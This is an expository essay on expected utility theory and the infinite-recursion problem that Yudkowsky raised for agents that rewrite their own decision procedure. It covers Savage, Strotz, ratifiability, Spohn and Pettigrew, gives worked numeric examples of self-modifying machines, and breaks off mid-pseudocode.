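# Expected utility maximisation and the agent that rewrites its own decision procedure

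## Expected utility theory and the place of the chooser

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in economics, statistics and philosophy. An agent (a person, a firm or a machine that makes choices) has several options and does not know which of several possible conditions of the world holds. The agent assigns each possible result a number, called its utility. The theory ranks each option by the average of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the conditions, and a rational agent picks an option with the highest average. The agent is an idealisation. *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013) describes normative decision theory as the study of what a perfectly rational agent with infinite computing power would choose.

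A computer program can be an expected utility maximiser, and it may be able to edit the code it uses to make choices. In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, argued that the classical theory runs into an infinite recursion when a maximiser considers changing its own source code, including the code that makes the changes. Judging that claim requires knowing what the theory contains and what place it gives the chooser.

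### States, consequences and acts

The best-known version of expected utility theory comes from the American statistician Leonard Savage. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972; first edition 1954) begins by defining the world as whatever object the person is concerned about. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and exactly one state is true. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state.

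In Savage's example, a cook making an omelet has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and a sixth, still unbroken, may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. "Break into bowl" is the function that gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, and no omelet and five ruined eggs if it is rotten. "Break into saucer" gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and a five-egg omelet if it is rotten, with a saucer to wash in both cases. He treats two acts as the same act if they have the same consequences in every state.

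The expected utility of an act a is

EU(a) = Σ P(s) · u(a(s)), summed over all states s,

where P(s) is the probability of the state s, a(s) is the consequence of the act in that state, and u(a(s)) is the utility of that consequence. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew works through a small case: Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, imagines a patient who has one of two illnesses and a choice of two medicines. The patient's present condition has utility 3.

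| Act | Illness 1 (probability 0.4) | Illness 2 (probability 0.6) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.4 |
| Medicine 2 | 0 | 10 | 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

The patient should take medicine 2, even though it is the only option that could leave the patient worse off than now.

The model covers more cases than so small a table suggests. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet, Savage wrote, the problem has four states instead of two. He also considered the objection that one decision leads to another, since a cook who ruins the omelet must still find some breakfast. He replied that the list of acts had been too short, because "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast" is also an act. A chain of decisions then becomes the choice of a single plan, made once at the start. Savage handles both cases by adding columns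 or rows to the table, and one might hope to add a change of source code in the same way.

### What the table leaves out

Someone has to draw up the table before the formula can be applied. Taken to its extreme, Savage's method would have a person choose, now, one policy covering every detail of the rest of their life. He called that "utterly ridiculous", because people cannot plan even a picnic or a game of chess in this way. In practice, they isolate a small world with a few states and a few acts, and apply the method there. Savage could not formulate criteria for choosing that small world and suspected that no complete and sharp ones exist. Choosing which table to use is therefore also a decision, but it is not among the acts listed in the table.

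Savage's system also leaves out the chooser. *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2018) lists its components as a set of states, a set of consequences, a set of acts, and a preference relation over the acts. The agent is present only as that relation, although facts about the agent can appear in the cells of the table, since Savage remarked that one might call consequences states of the person. A cell can hold "the patient is cured" or "the patient has become bad at arithmetic". But the table has no entry for the step in which someone multiplies 0.4 by 9, adds 1.8, compares 5.4 with 6 and picks the larger number.

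On the usual reading, that step cannot be one of the states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes states as features of the world over which the agent has no control, and an agent does control its own choice. Savage adds another obstacle in a footnote, where he writes that a person who behaves logically cannot be uncertain about decidable mathematical propositions, meaning those that a mechanical calculation can settle. Such a person knows every digit of π. The result of an expected utility calculation from given numbers is also a decidable proposition, so Savage's ideal person takes no time to calculate it and is never surprised by it. He conceded that the assumption is "far from vacuous".

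Some philosophers take this as a reason to change the framework. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein argue in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (2025) that an agent who is part of the physical world must be able to represent every proposition it can entertain, including propositions about itself. They also argue that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's theory suits this better than Savage's. Jeffrey's theory assigns probabilities to the agent's own acts, which is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Isaac Levi thought such probabilities made no sense, while James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz hold that they are meaningful and often necessary for deliberation.

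Pettigrew leaves Savage's framework unchanged and puts rules of choice into the table as options. He defines a decision theory as a function that takes a decision problem, and where needed the agent's attitudes, and returns the set of permissible options. In his second-level problem, the options are decision theories, and each state specifies which ordinary problem the agent will face, in enough detail to determine the utility each theory would yield. Savage's version of expected utility theory recommends itself, while many of its rivals do not recommend themselves. A rule of choice can therefore be coherently evaluated by that same rule. But Pettigrew keeps the two levels separate. The ordinary problems are tables of two acts and two states with the utilities already filled in, and none of them includes the option of adopting another decision theory. He also assumes that an agent who adopts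 a theory will pick an option the theory permits, which a programmer could not take for granted.

### What the representation theorems prove

The usual reason given for averaging utilities, and the usual account of where the numbers come from, is a representation theorem. This is a proof that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions ranks options as if by their expected utility.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the first famous representation theorem in the 1940s, for lotteries with known probabilities. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. The zero and the unit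 are arbitrary, as on a thermometer. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok has 4, and the ranking of all lotteries stays the same. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a utility function exists exactly when the person's preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that the person can compare any two lotteries, and transitivity that the comparisons do not run in a circle. Continuity requires that a small enough chance of a bad prize never outweighs a gain. Independence requires that a part shared by two lotteries makes no difference to which of them the person prefers.

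Savage's theorem derives probabilities from preferences instead of assuming they are known. If a person would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, they think heads is more likely. Savage used six axioms to derive a single probability function over the states, and a utility function fixed except for its zero and unit, such that the person prefers one act to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Joyce (2009), in *Savage's Theory*, describes the aim as justifying expected utility maximisation by deriving it from plausible claims about rational preference. The proof requires the person to have preferences over every possible function from states to consequences, including many acts that nobody could perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walk that is miserable and wet whether or not it rains.

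These proofs derive probabilities and utilities from preferences; they do not describe a machine that starts with those numbers and works out what to do. The *Decision Theory* article on Encyclopedia.com says that the theory offers expected utility maximisation as a standard for the results of decision procedures, not as a procedure itself. An agent that has never heard of utility can meet the standard. In their notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson add that the probabilities and utilities the theorem yields need not be the agent's real beliefs and desires, and that another formula might fit the agent's psychology better. They still think the best explanation of such orderly preferences is usually that the agent has those beliefs and desires.

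A defender of the theory can therefore reply to Yudkowsky that we can use a standard to judge choices without explaining how a machine would meet it. The reply is fair for Savage's purpose, since he wanted to use the axioms to check his own decisions for consistency. It does not help someone who wants to build an agent that maximises expected utility, because that person has to write the procedure down.

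### Programs, policies and evaluators

A program is a finite written text that, when run, computes the agent's acts. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's act for every history of acts and observations. Many programs can compute the same policy.

In the example of the two medicines, suppose that tests keep changing the probability p of illness 1. One program computes both expected utilities each time, 9p + 3(1 − p) for medicine 1 and 10(1 − p) for medicine 2, and picks the medicine with the higher one. Another program picks medicine 1 if p is above 0.4375 and medicine 2 otherwise. The two expected utilities are equal at p = 0.4375, so if the longer program also picks medicine 2 in a tie, the programs agree for every value of p and compute the same policy. Both are maximisers by the standard of the representation theorems, but only the longer program has an evaluator, the part that computes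 expected utilities and picks the highest. This difference matters when something outside the policy changes. If a new drug makes medicine 1 work better, an engineer can correct one utility in the longer program but has to work out a new threshold for the shorter one.

A self-modification is an act whose consequence is that a different program, called the successor, chooses the later acts, possibly with a different evaluator. Savage's definitions allow such an act because a consequence may be anything. But the utility of that consequence is hard to assign, because it depends on what the successor will do. Choosing one complete plan at the start, as Savage proposes, does not resolve this difficulty, because it assumes that whoever chose the plan will carry it out.

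### Recursion, fixed points and programs that contain themselves

A definition that refers to itself can be sound. The factorial of a whole number n, written n!, is the product of the numbers from 1 to n, and mathematicians often define it in terms of itself, with 0! = 1 and n! = n × (n − 1)! for larger n. Finding 3! requires 2!, which requires 1!, which requires 0!, which is 1. Working back up gives 1! = 1, 2! = 2 and 3! = 6. This recursion is well-founded because each step refers to a smaller case, and after finitely many steps the calculation reaches a base case that refers to no other case. The equation n! = (n + 1)!/(n + 1) is also true, but it is useless as a method of calculation, because finding 3! would require 4!, then 5!, and so on without end.

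An equation can also determine a value without reducing it to a base case. The equation x = x/2 + 3 has the unknown on both sides, and its only solution is x = 6. This value is called a fixed point because substituting it into the right-hand side gives 6 again. Repeated substitution approaches it from other starting values. Starting from 0, we get 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, with each result closer to 6. Other equations have no fixed point, such as x = x + 1, or many, such as x = x, which every number satisfies.

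The American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can obtain its own full text and use it in any computation. This result, his recursion theorem, means that a program can reason about its whole self. The program doesn't have to store a complete copy of its text, which would have to contain a copy of that copy, and so on, because it can rebuild the text from a recipe.

For any computable task that takes a program's text as input, such as counting its characters, we can write a program that performs the task on its own text. We start with a helper program A that accepts a text t. A writes out a new program, "run t with t as its input", and then performs the task on that new program. We call the program "run A with A as its input" E. When E runs, A receives its own text as t and writes out "run A with A as its input", which is exactly the text of E. A then performs the task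 on that text, so if the task is counting characters, E counts its own characters and stops.

Self-reference is therefore harmless in itself, and an agent can examine its own source code while it deliberates. But the theorem does not give the agent the result of running that code. Suppose a program obtains its own text and tries to learn its output by running that text from the beginning. The copy does the same and starts another copy. Each copy has the same task as the one before, so the process never reaches a base case. Written as an equation, the program's rule is again x = x, which is true for every x and so does not determine the output.

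An agent considering a change to its own evaluator risks an infinite regress. The value of the change depends on how the modified agent will act, which depends on how that agent evaluates its options, and it may be considering a change of its own. If there is a time after which no program can change, the agent can start there and work backwards. Otherwise, the expected utility formula does not provide a base case for the recursion.

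## Treating one's own choices as part of the decision problem, from 1955

Half a century before Yudkowsky wrote about source code, economists were studying agents whose evaluations change over time. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who plans how to spread consumption over the future and can reconsider the plan at any later date. Strotz concluded that, in general, the person would not keep to the plan even if everything turned out as expected.

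A person may abandon an earlier plan because of discounting, the practice of giving less weight to later satisfactions. If the weight depends on how far off a date is, it changes as the date approaches, and the person may come to rank the remaining options differently. Strotz wrote of someone abandoning yesterday's plan that "to-day he is a different person with a new discount function". The later self evaluates options differently, although nobody has edited the way this person evaluates them.

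### Naive and sophisticated planners

Strotz worked in continuous time, but three periods are enough to show the effect. Suppose a person owns a bond and can cash it once, for a utility of 4 in period 1, 6 in period 2 or 10 in period 3. The person gives full weight to the present and half weight to any later period. The table shows how much the person values each option when deciding in each period.

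| Deciding in | Cash in period 1 | Cash in period 2 | Cash in period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Period 2 | – | 6 | 5 |
| Period 3 | – | – | 10 |

Economists call a planner naive if the planner assumes that their later selves will keep the plan. In period 1 the naive planner likes period 3 best and waits. But in period 2 the planner prefers 6 now to 10 later, because the later 10 counts at half weight, and so cashes the bond. Valued from period 1, that 6 is worth 3, less than the 4 the planner could have taken then.

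A sophisticated planner predicts what their later selves will choose by working backwards from the last period, a method called backward induction. Anyone who still has the bond in period 3 will cash it. In period 2, cashing the bond is worth 6 and waiting is worth 5, so the planner would cash it. Waiting in period 1 is therefore worth only 3, so the planner takes the 4 at once. Strotz called this the strategy of consistent planning, and described its aim as finding "the best plan among those that he will actually follow".

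He also described precommitment, in which the person removes options from later selves. If a trustee could lock the bond away until period 3, the person in period 1 would get 5 instead of 4, and would sacrifice up to 1 unit of utility for this. Strotz's examples include savings clubs with poor returns and his choice to have his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, which meant forgoing interest he could have used. He thought uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities keeps people from precommitting more often, and also makes them willing to give something up to keep options open.

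Discounting at a constant rate causes no conflict. Suppose each period of delay multiplies the weight by 0.7. In period 1 the three options are then worth 4, 4.2 and 4.9, so the person plans to wait until period 3. In period 2 the choice is between 6 and 7, so the person still waits. Strotz proved that, in general, only a constant discount rate keeps plans safe from revision.

Expected utility theory can therefore represent a successor with a different evaluator, provided the agent knows what that evaluator is and there is a last choice to work back from. But in Strotz's model the evaluator changes as time passes, without the person choosing the new one. The sophisticated planner also predicts only later choices, not the one being made now.

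### Probabilities for the act under deliberation

Isaac Levi and the German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn thought that agents should not predict the choice they are currently making. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak and a strong version of this thesis. The weak version is that an agent choosing among options does not give any of them probability zero or one. The strong version is that the agent gives them no probabilities at all. Levi allowed agents to predict their own later choices just as they would predict someone else's, so neither version threatens backward induction.

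The idea has some intuitive support. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a volunteer whose thoughts and behaviour neuroscientists can control through a brain chip. The neuroscientists say they will send the volunteer for a walk at lunchtime, and the volunteer believes them and predicts a walk. This prediction rests on evidence, so it is not the same as a decision to take a walk, which would rest on reasons for acting.

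Spohn argued that probabilities for one's own acts play no role in decisions, since the formula for expected utility contains the probabilities of states but not of acts. He also argued, in 1977, that bets cannot reveal such probabilities. On Rabinowicz's reconstruction, suppose act A is worth 4 less than act B. A bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if the agent does A brings a net gain of 5, which makes A the better act, so the agent should take the bet and do A. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 brings a gain of only 2, so the agent should refuse it and do B. Yet the ratio of price to prize is two thirds in both cases, and for a bet on the weather only that ratio would matter. Rabinowicz objects that the argument assumes the agent is certain to do A after taking the first bet. That is a prediction of one's own act with probability one, which the weak thesis rules out.

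*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi, 2007) defends a different argument. An agent prefers a to b, and someone offers a bet that pays a prize if the agent chooses a. The agent can take the bet and choose a, so it loses nothing by paying any price up to the full prize. If the highest acceptable price measures probability, the probability of a is one. The agent is then certain of choosing a, and b is no longer a serious possibility. The same reasoning applies to every decision, so the only options left would be the rational ones, and a theory of choice would never rule anything out. Levi called this "death to any non trivial account of rational choice" and concluded that agents should not assign the probabilities that lead to it.

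Rabinowicz replies that an agent may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do each on its own. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be ready to swerve and accelerate, but will not accelerate if they have any doubt that they will swerve. Similarly, an agent who doubts whether they will choose option a has reason to refuse a bet that can at best break even. Levi answers that an agent with such a doubt does not fully control the act and is predicting it as an observer would. He grants that probabilities for one's options need not be incoherent, but calls them "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned".

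Much of the dispute depends on how one defines a degree of belief. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that Levi's slogan holds if we define degrees of belief by the bets a person would accept, but fails if we trivially extend that definition. In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek rejects the main arguments for the thesis and suggests theoretical uses for the disputed probabilities.

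The weak thesis matters even to someone who doesn't care about bets. In Levi's view, an agent that is certain it will not do A no longer has A as an option, and a program that reads its own code might reach such certainty by calculation. There may also be limits on what anyone can calculate. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) claims that an observer cannot always predict a free agent, even with full information about the agent and the situation and no random process in the agent.

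### Ratifiability as a fixed point

Probabilities of acts seem most likely to be useful when an act is evidence about its own results. Richard Jeffrey devised a test for such cases in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). The agent supposes that it has chosen an act and updates its beliefs on that supposition. The act is ratifiable if it still looks best.

Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, states the condition for causal decision theory, which values an act for what it would bring about and not for what it merely indicates. Let U(B || A) be the expected utility the agent would assign to B after irrevocably deciding on A. Then A is ratifiable if

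U(A || A) ≥ U(B || A) for every alternative B.

Ratifiability is a fixed-point condition. Let best(A) be the act with the highest expected utility on the supposition that the agent has chosen A. Leaving ties aside, A is ratifiable exactly when best(A) = A. For Pettigrew's patient, choosing a medicine gives no evidence about which illness they have, so medicine 2 is best whichever medicine they suppose they have chosen. Medicine 2 is therefore the fixed point, and so it is ratifiable.

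Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a harder case, Death in Damascus, in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death's appointment book names a city, and the entry depends on a reliable prediction of where the man will be. He can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, and he survives only if Death goes to the other city. Survival is worth 10, death 0, and the journey −2.

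| Act | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 8 | −2 |

Suppose the prediction is right nine times out of ten, whichever city the man chooses. If he supposes that he has chosen Aleppo, Death is there with probability 0.9:

U(go || go) = 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1

U(stay || go) = 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

Staying looks better. If he supposes instead that he has chosen Damascus, Death is there with probability 0.9:

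U(stay || stay) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1

U(go || stay) = 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7

Now going looks better, so best(go) = stay and best(stay) = go, and neither act is ratifiable. If a program kept replacing its tentative choice with the act that is best supposing that choice, it would alternate between the two cities forever, even though each expected utility is easy to calculate.

Joyce's solution lets the agent be partly inclined towards each act. He uses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, in which an act gains probability when its expected utility is above the average for the agent's situation and loses probability when it is below. In the Damascus case, let p be the man's probability of going to Aleppo. Death is then in Aleppo with probability 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. At p = 0.375 this probability is 0.4 and both acts have expected utility 4. Neither act then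 gains or loses probability, so the man is in equilibrium and may do either. The problem therefore has a fixed point, which is a state of mind rather than an act. Researchers on self-predicting programs later used randomised answers for a similar purpose.

Joyce developed this account to answer Andy Egan's Murder Lesion case. In it, shooting a tyrant would do good, but only if your aim is steady. Thirty per cent of people have a brain lesion that makes them miss. Of those with the lesion, 70 per cent have the nerve to shoot, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. A hit is worth 10, a miss −10 and refraining 0. If your probability of having the lesion is 0.3, shooting has an expected utility of 4. Egan thought that causal decision theory therefore recommends shooting, and that this is the wrong choice. But 75 per cent of people who shoot have the lesion, so once you suppose that you have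 decided to shoot, the expected utility of shooting falls to −5.

According to Joyce, the theory is only a way to evaluate acts using your current beliefs. He thinks you should not act on an evaluation until it reflects everything you know about what your acts would cause, which can include how likely you are to perform them. The initial value of 4 is based on a probability of only 0.28 that you will shoot. Once you notice that you favour shooting, you have evidence that you have the lesion.

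This is a good answer to the charge that probabilities for one's own acts are useless, and in such a case they are also hard to avoid. Rabinowicz points out that an agent who has the conditional probabilities from acts to states and from states to acts can work out the unconditional probabilities of the acts. In Murder Lesion the given figures yield 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28. Someone who wants to keep this number out of deliberation must also leave out the figures that imply it.

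The method also has gaps. Joyce describes two ways of revising the other beliefs as the act probabilities change. The first leads to an equilibrium in which you shoot with probability 0.6, and the second to one in which you shoot with probability 0.4. He prefers the second but admits that he has no principled argument against the first. Tossing a coin does not always help either. If the result of the toss is unrelated to the lesion, the value of tossing lies strictly between the values of shooting and refraining, so one of those acts is better than tossing.

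Some decision problems have no equilibrium, because no act is ratifiable and the agent cannot settle into stable indecision either. Wolfgang Schwarz describes such cases in *Posts on: Decision Theory* and says he is unsure what to make of them. He also considers an agent whose only basic desire is to avoid maximising expected utility. If one act had higher expected utility than another, choosing the lower one would satisfy this desire, which would seem to make it the better choice. Schwarz thinks all the options must therefore have equal expected utility, though he says the argument is not trivial. The agent would then maximise expected utility whatever it did, so it could never satisfy its desire.

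### Reflexive decision graphs

In all these cases the agent reasons about its choice, but the model does not include the decision process among the causes. Spohn includes it in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*. He draws decision problems as graphs in which each node is a variable and each arrow stands for direct causal influence. An ordinary decision graph has nodes for acts and for other occurrences, and no arrow leads into an act. Spohn derives that rule from the principle that agents have no probabilities for their acts. A variable with causes in the graph needs probabilities given those causes, so under this principle an act cannot have causes in the graph.

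A reflexive decision graph adds decision nodes, which represent the agent's whole decision situation, including the beliefs and desires that lead to an intention. Each act's only cause in the graph is its decision node. But a decision node may have other effects, because people show their intentions in their faces and gestures before they act.

The toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983, depends on these other effects. A scientist will pay you ten thousand dollars if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner reads your intention, and payment does not depend on whether you drink. In the ordinary graph, drinking leads to illness and the scan leads to payment, with no arrow between the two chains. At noon the payment is already settled, so you will refuse the toxin. You know this the evening before,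 so it seems you cannot intend to drink.

Spohn's reflexive graph has a decision node before midnight, with one arrow to drinking and another to the scan. Deciding to drink brings the money and a few hours of illness, while deciding not to drink brings neither, so the agent should decide to drink and then do so. Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would not also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. Causal decision theorists usually advise taking both boxes. Spohn argues that they should take only the closed one, if their disposition to do so caused the prediction.

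Both results require a strong notion of being decided. For Spohn, it includes refusing to reconsider and not even thinking that one might. This is a precommitment that no one else enforces, and Strotz's planners would doubt that their later selves would respect it. Spohn concedes that his treatment of the Newcomb case is weak because it requires people to have been committed to taking one box all along, without ever having thought about it.

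The graph also has a circularity problem, because it is supposed to represent the agent's present decision situation but contains that situation as one of its nodes. The node cannot hold a complete copy of the graph, so Spohn requires it to stand for a smaller model, which he derives from the full graph in two steps. He deletes the present decision node, linking the variables it connected, and then removes any arrows that lead into the acts now under decision. In the toxin puzzle, this leaves an arrow from drinking to the earlier scan. Spohn calls it a "shadow arrow" because it represents a common cause, not an influence on the past.

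The agent calculates expected utilities in this smaller model. The full graph adds only the agent's certainty about its present situation and whatever follows from it, including probabilities for the present acts. Spohn says this addition does not affect the choice, so his principle that agents have no probabilities for their acts applies again to the acts now being decided. The calculation is no longer circular because it omits the node that stands for the deliberating agent.

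Spohn's framework is less restrictive about later decisions, where the agent may expect its probabilities and utilities to change in any way, including through forgetting or a change of preferences. The solution again starts at the last decision node and works backwards, much as Strotz's sophisticated planner does. Spohn writes of the exact rule for such sequences, "I don't know, and I think nobody knows." But his definition requires the agent to believe that it will follow that rule, whatever it is, at every later node. The graph can therefore include a successor with different beliefs and desires, but not an act that gives the successor a different decision rule.

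### Decision theories as options

In Pettigrew's second-level problem, the options are decision rules. He calls a decision theory self-recommending if it is among the permissible choices when an agent uses it to choose a theory. He argues that a theory that fails this test cannot be correct, because it could never be irrational to use the correct account of rationality.

To rank the theories, the agent needs a probability distribution over all the ordinary decisions it might face, with utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each second-level state specifies the decision, the true state of the world and the option the agent will pick in a tie. This determines which option each theory would lead the agent to choose, and the theory's utility is the utility of that option. Pettigrew also assumes that the decision, the state of the world and the tie-breaker are probabilistically independent.

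Expected utility theory then passes because it selects a best option in every table, judged by the patient's own probabilities, so no other rule can have a higher average over all the tables. In the example of the two medicines, medicine 2 is worth 6 by those probabilities and medicine 1 is worth 5.4, so expected utility theory selects medicine 2. A rival rule called Maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case, selects medicine 1, because its worst result is 3 and that of medicine 2 is 0.

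Several rival theories fail the test. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory lets people give extra weight to bad outcomes. In some cases Pettigrew calculated, a risk-averse version of the theory ranked less risk-averse versions above itself. Yet passing the test is weak evidence for a theory. Maximin passes because all theories have the same worst case, a decision table in which both options yield 0 in the true state. A theory that permits everything also passes. Pettigrew accepts this and uses the test only to rule out theories. He proves the result for Savage's version of expected utility theory, where the states are independent of the acts, and leaves the causal and evidential versions for later work.

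The proof also depends on valuing a theory only by the option it selects. Suppose a sponsor gives 1 extra unit of utility to any patient who uses Maximin. In the medicine case, Maximin is then worth 6.4 and expected utility theory 6, so an expected utility maximiser should switch to Maximin. A maximiser can coherently rank another rule above its own, as long as the table includes the consequences of using each rule.

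In Pettigrew's problem that work is finished before the ranking begins, because the ordinary tables come with their utilities filled in. If one of those tables contains the option "adopt another theory", the utility of that option depends on what the new theory would select in later tables, which may also offer a change of theory, including a return to the old one. The evaluator then has to calculate what its possible successors would do instead of looking up the utility, and one of those successors may be a program running the same calculation.

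## The problem stated for source code, 2006 to 2011

Yudkowsky (2006) described an agent of this kind in *Re: Changing the value system of FAI*, posted on 7 May to SL4, a mailing list about advanced artificial intelligence. (FAI stands for Friendly AI, his name for an AI with goals that are good for people.) He was replying to Mikko Särelä, who had sent him ideas about how an AI might change its system of values, and he said he was stuck on a different problem. He could not describe rigorously how a classical Bayesian expected utility maximiser, meaning one that also updates its probabilities on evidence, would change its own source code, including the code that makes the changes. He wrote that classical decision theory "barfs on this due to an infinite recursion".

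He was working on a version in which the agent's goals stay the same whatever it learns about the world. He thought people, by contrast, revise their goals and principles as they learn. As a simplified model of such revision, he suggested a maximiser that acts as if a partly opaque box contained a description of its true utility function, which it could investigate. But he left this complication out because he thought it had nothing to do with the recursion, which on his account arises even when the agent's goals never change.

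The problem was still open in 2011, when the mathematician John Baez published an interview with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky imagined offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. If Gandhi knows what the pill does, he will refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die. By the same informal argument, a maximiser that can modify itself should preserve its utility function. Yudkowsky said he could not make the argument formal, because the existing formalisms for expected utility go into infinite loops when the agent modifies the part of itself that does the modifying. He also mentioned Löb's theorem, which limits what a proof system can prove about its own reliability. He expected that finding the right theorem to prove would be harder than proving it.

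He later made a milder claim. In the abstract for a talk at MIT, reproduced in *Cambridge Meetup*, he wrote that standard decision theories begin to give counterintuitive or incoherent results for agents with detailed knowledge of themselves.

Yudkowsky did not derive the recursion in the message or in the interview, and no transcript of the talk that Särelä watched seems to be available. The four cases below are therefore a reconstruction. They show where a recursion can arise, but Yudkowsky may have had a different derivation in mind.

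### Installing a program as an act

In *My Kind of Reflection*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI should treat the transistors inside it just like transistors it finds in its environment. An AI that rewrites itself is then trying to "optimize the expected utility of its source code", and it uses its current mind to predict the consequences. This suggests treating "install program q" as an ordinary act:

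EU(install q) = Σ P(s) · u(what happens in s if q runs), summed over all states s.

Suppose a machine makes parts, and each part has a utility of 1. On its slow setting it makes 1 part a day. On its fast setting it makes 2 parts on a dry day and none on a humid day. Each day is dry with probability 0.6, and the machine has to choose a setting without knowing the weather. The fast setting has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2, so the machine uses it every day.

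### Case 1: the new program is a lookup table

An engineer offers the machine a new program, a two-line table. The table reads a humidity gauge and selects the fast setting on dry days and the slow setting on humid days. Its expected output is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 parts a day. Installing it takes a day, during which the machine makes nothing. If the machine has ten days left, keeping the old program is worth 10 × 1.2 = 12 parts and installing the table is worth 9 × 1.6 = 14.4, so the machine should install the table.

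The table has no evaluator, so after the change nothing in the machine will compute an expected utility again. Expected utility theory can still rank an act that deletes the evaluator. Before the change, the evaluator can look up what the table will do in each kind of weather and average the results, as it would for any other act. A table with a million lines would take longer to read, but the calculation would be the same.

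### Case 2: the new program is a maximiser, and there is a last day

The next example leaves out the weather. The machine makes one part a day, and on any day it can stop production to install a better version of itself, which makes one more part a day. The better version is also a maximiser and can improve itself in the same way. The owner will scrap the machine after three days.

Let V(n, y) be the largest number of parts the machine can still make when it has n days left and makes y parts a day. Each day it can make parts or install the next version, so

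V(n, y) = max( y + V(n − 1, y), V(n − 1, y + 1) ), and V(0, y) = 0.

| Parts per day | 1 day left | 2 days left | 3 days left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

On the last day the machine makes parts, because a new version would have no time to make any. With three days left and an output of 1 part a day, making a part first gives a total of 1 + 2 = 3. Installing the better version first gives 4, because that version makes 2 parts on each of the two remaining days. The machine should therefore install it first.

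This is backward induction, which Strotz's sophisticated planner also uses. The successor's evaluator may be identical to the present program's, but the recursion still reaches a base case because the successor always has fewer days left.

In this setting the argument about Gandhi's pill becomes a calculation. Suppose the machine could spend the first day installing a successor whose utility function rewards scrap metal, and which would make 5 kilograms of it a day and no parts. The machine uses the successor's utilities to predict what the successor will do, and its own utilities to judge the result. Because the successor would make no parts, installing it is worth 0 to the machine. The best alternative is worth 4, so the machine chooses that instead. An agent can therefore have a formal reason to keep its utility function, as long as there is a last day and the agent can predict what each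 successor will do.

### Case 3: there is no last day

Suppose the owner never scraps the machine, but every night there is a probability of 0.1 that it breaks down for good. If the machine makes 1 part a day, the expected number of parts from today onwards, V, satisfies

V = 1 + 0.9V.

Subtracting 0.9V from both sides gives 0.1V = 1, so V = 10. This value is a fixed point, so finding it doesn't require working back from a last day.

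The machine can use such values to decide whether to modify itself. Suppose it can spend one day installing a program that makes 2 parts a day. The new program would be worth 20 on the day it starts, but there is a 0.1 chance that the machine breaks down before then. Installing it is therefore worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is more than the 10 from not installing it.

These answers depend on the risk of a breakdown. If the machine could never break down, the equation would be V = 1 + V, which no finite number satisfies. If it also made no parts and spent every day installing a fresh copy of itself, each installation would be worth whatever the copy was worth, and the copy would do the same the next day. The equation would then be V = V, which every number satisfies, even though the machine would never make a part.

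Suppose the evaluator settles on V = 5, and the only alternative is to make a single part and stop, which is worth 1. The machine installs a copy because 5 is more than 1. The next day, the copy makes the same comparison and installs another. No part is ever made, even though all the copies' calculations agree. Adding the risk of a breakdown removes the error, because V = 0.9V has only the solution V = 0. Later formal models of self-modification similarly obtain definite values by discounting future utility.

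### Case 4: the new program contains the evaluator that is now running

In the other cases, someone had already described what the successor would do. A machine that considers installing a program may have only the program's text, and must work out from it what the program will choose. Suppose the machine is itself running program q, and installing a copy of q takes no time. The machine can make one part and stop, or it can install q, which will have the same two options.

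```
choose(options):
    return the option with the highest value(option)

value(option):
    if option is "make a part and stop":
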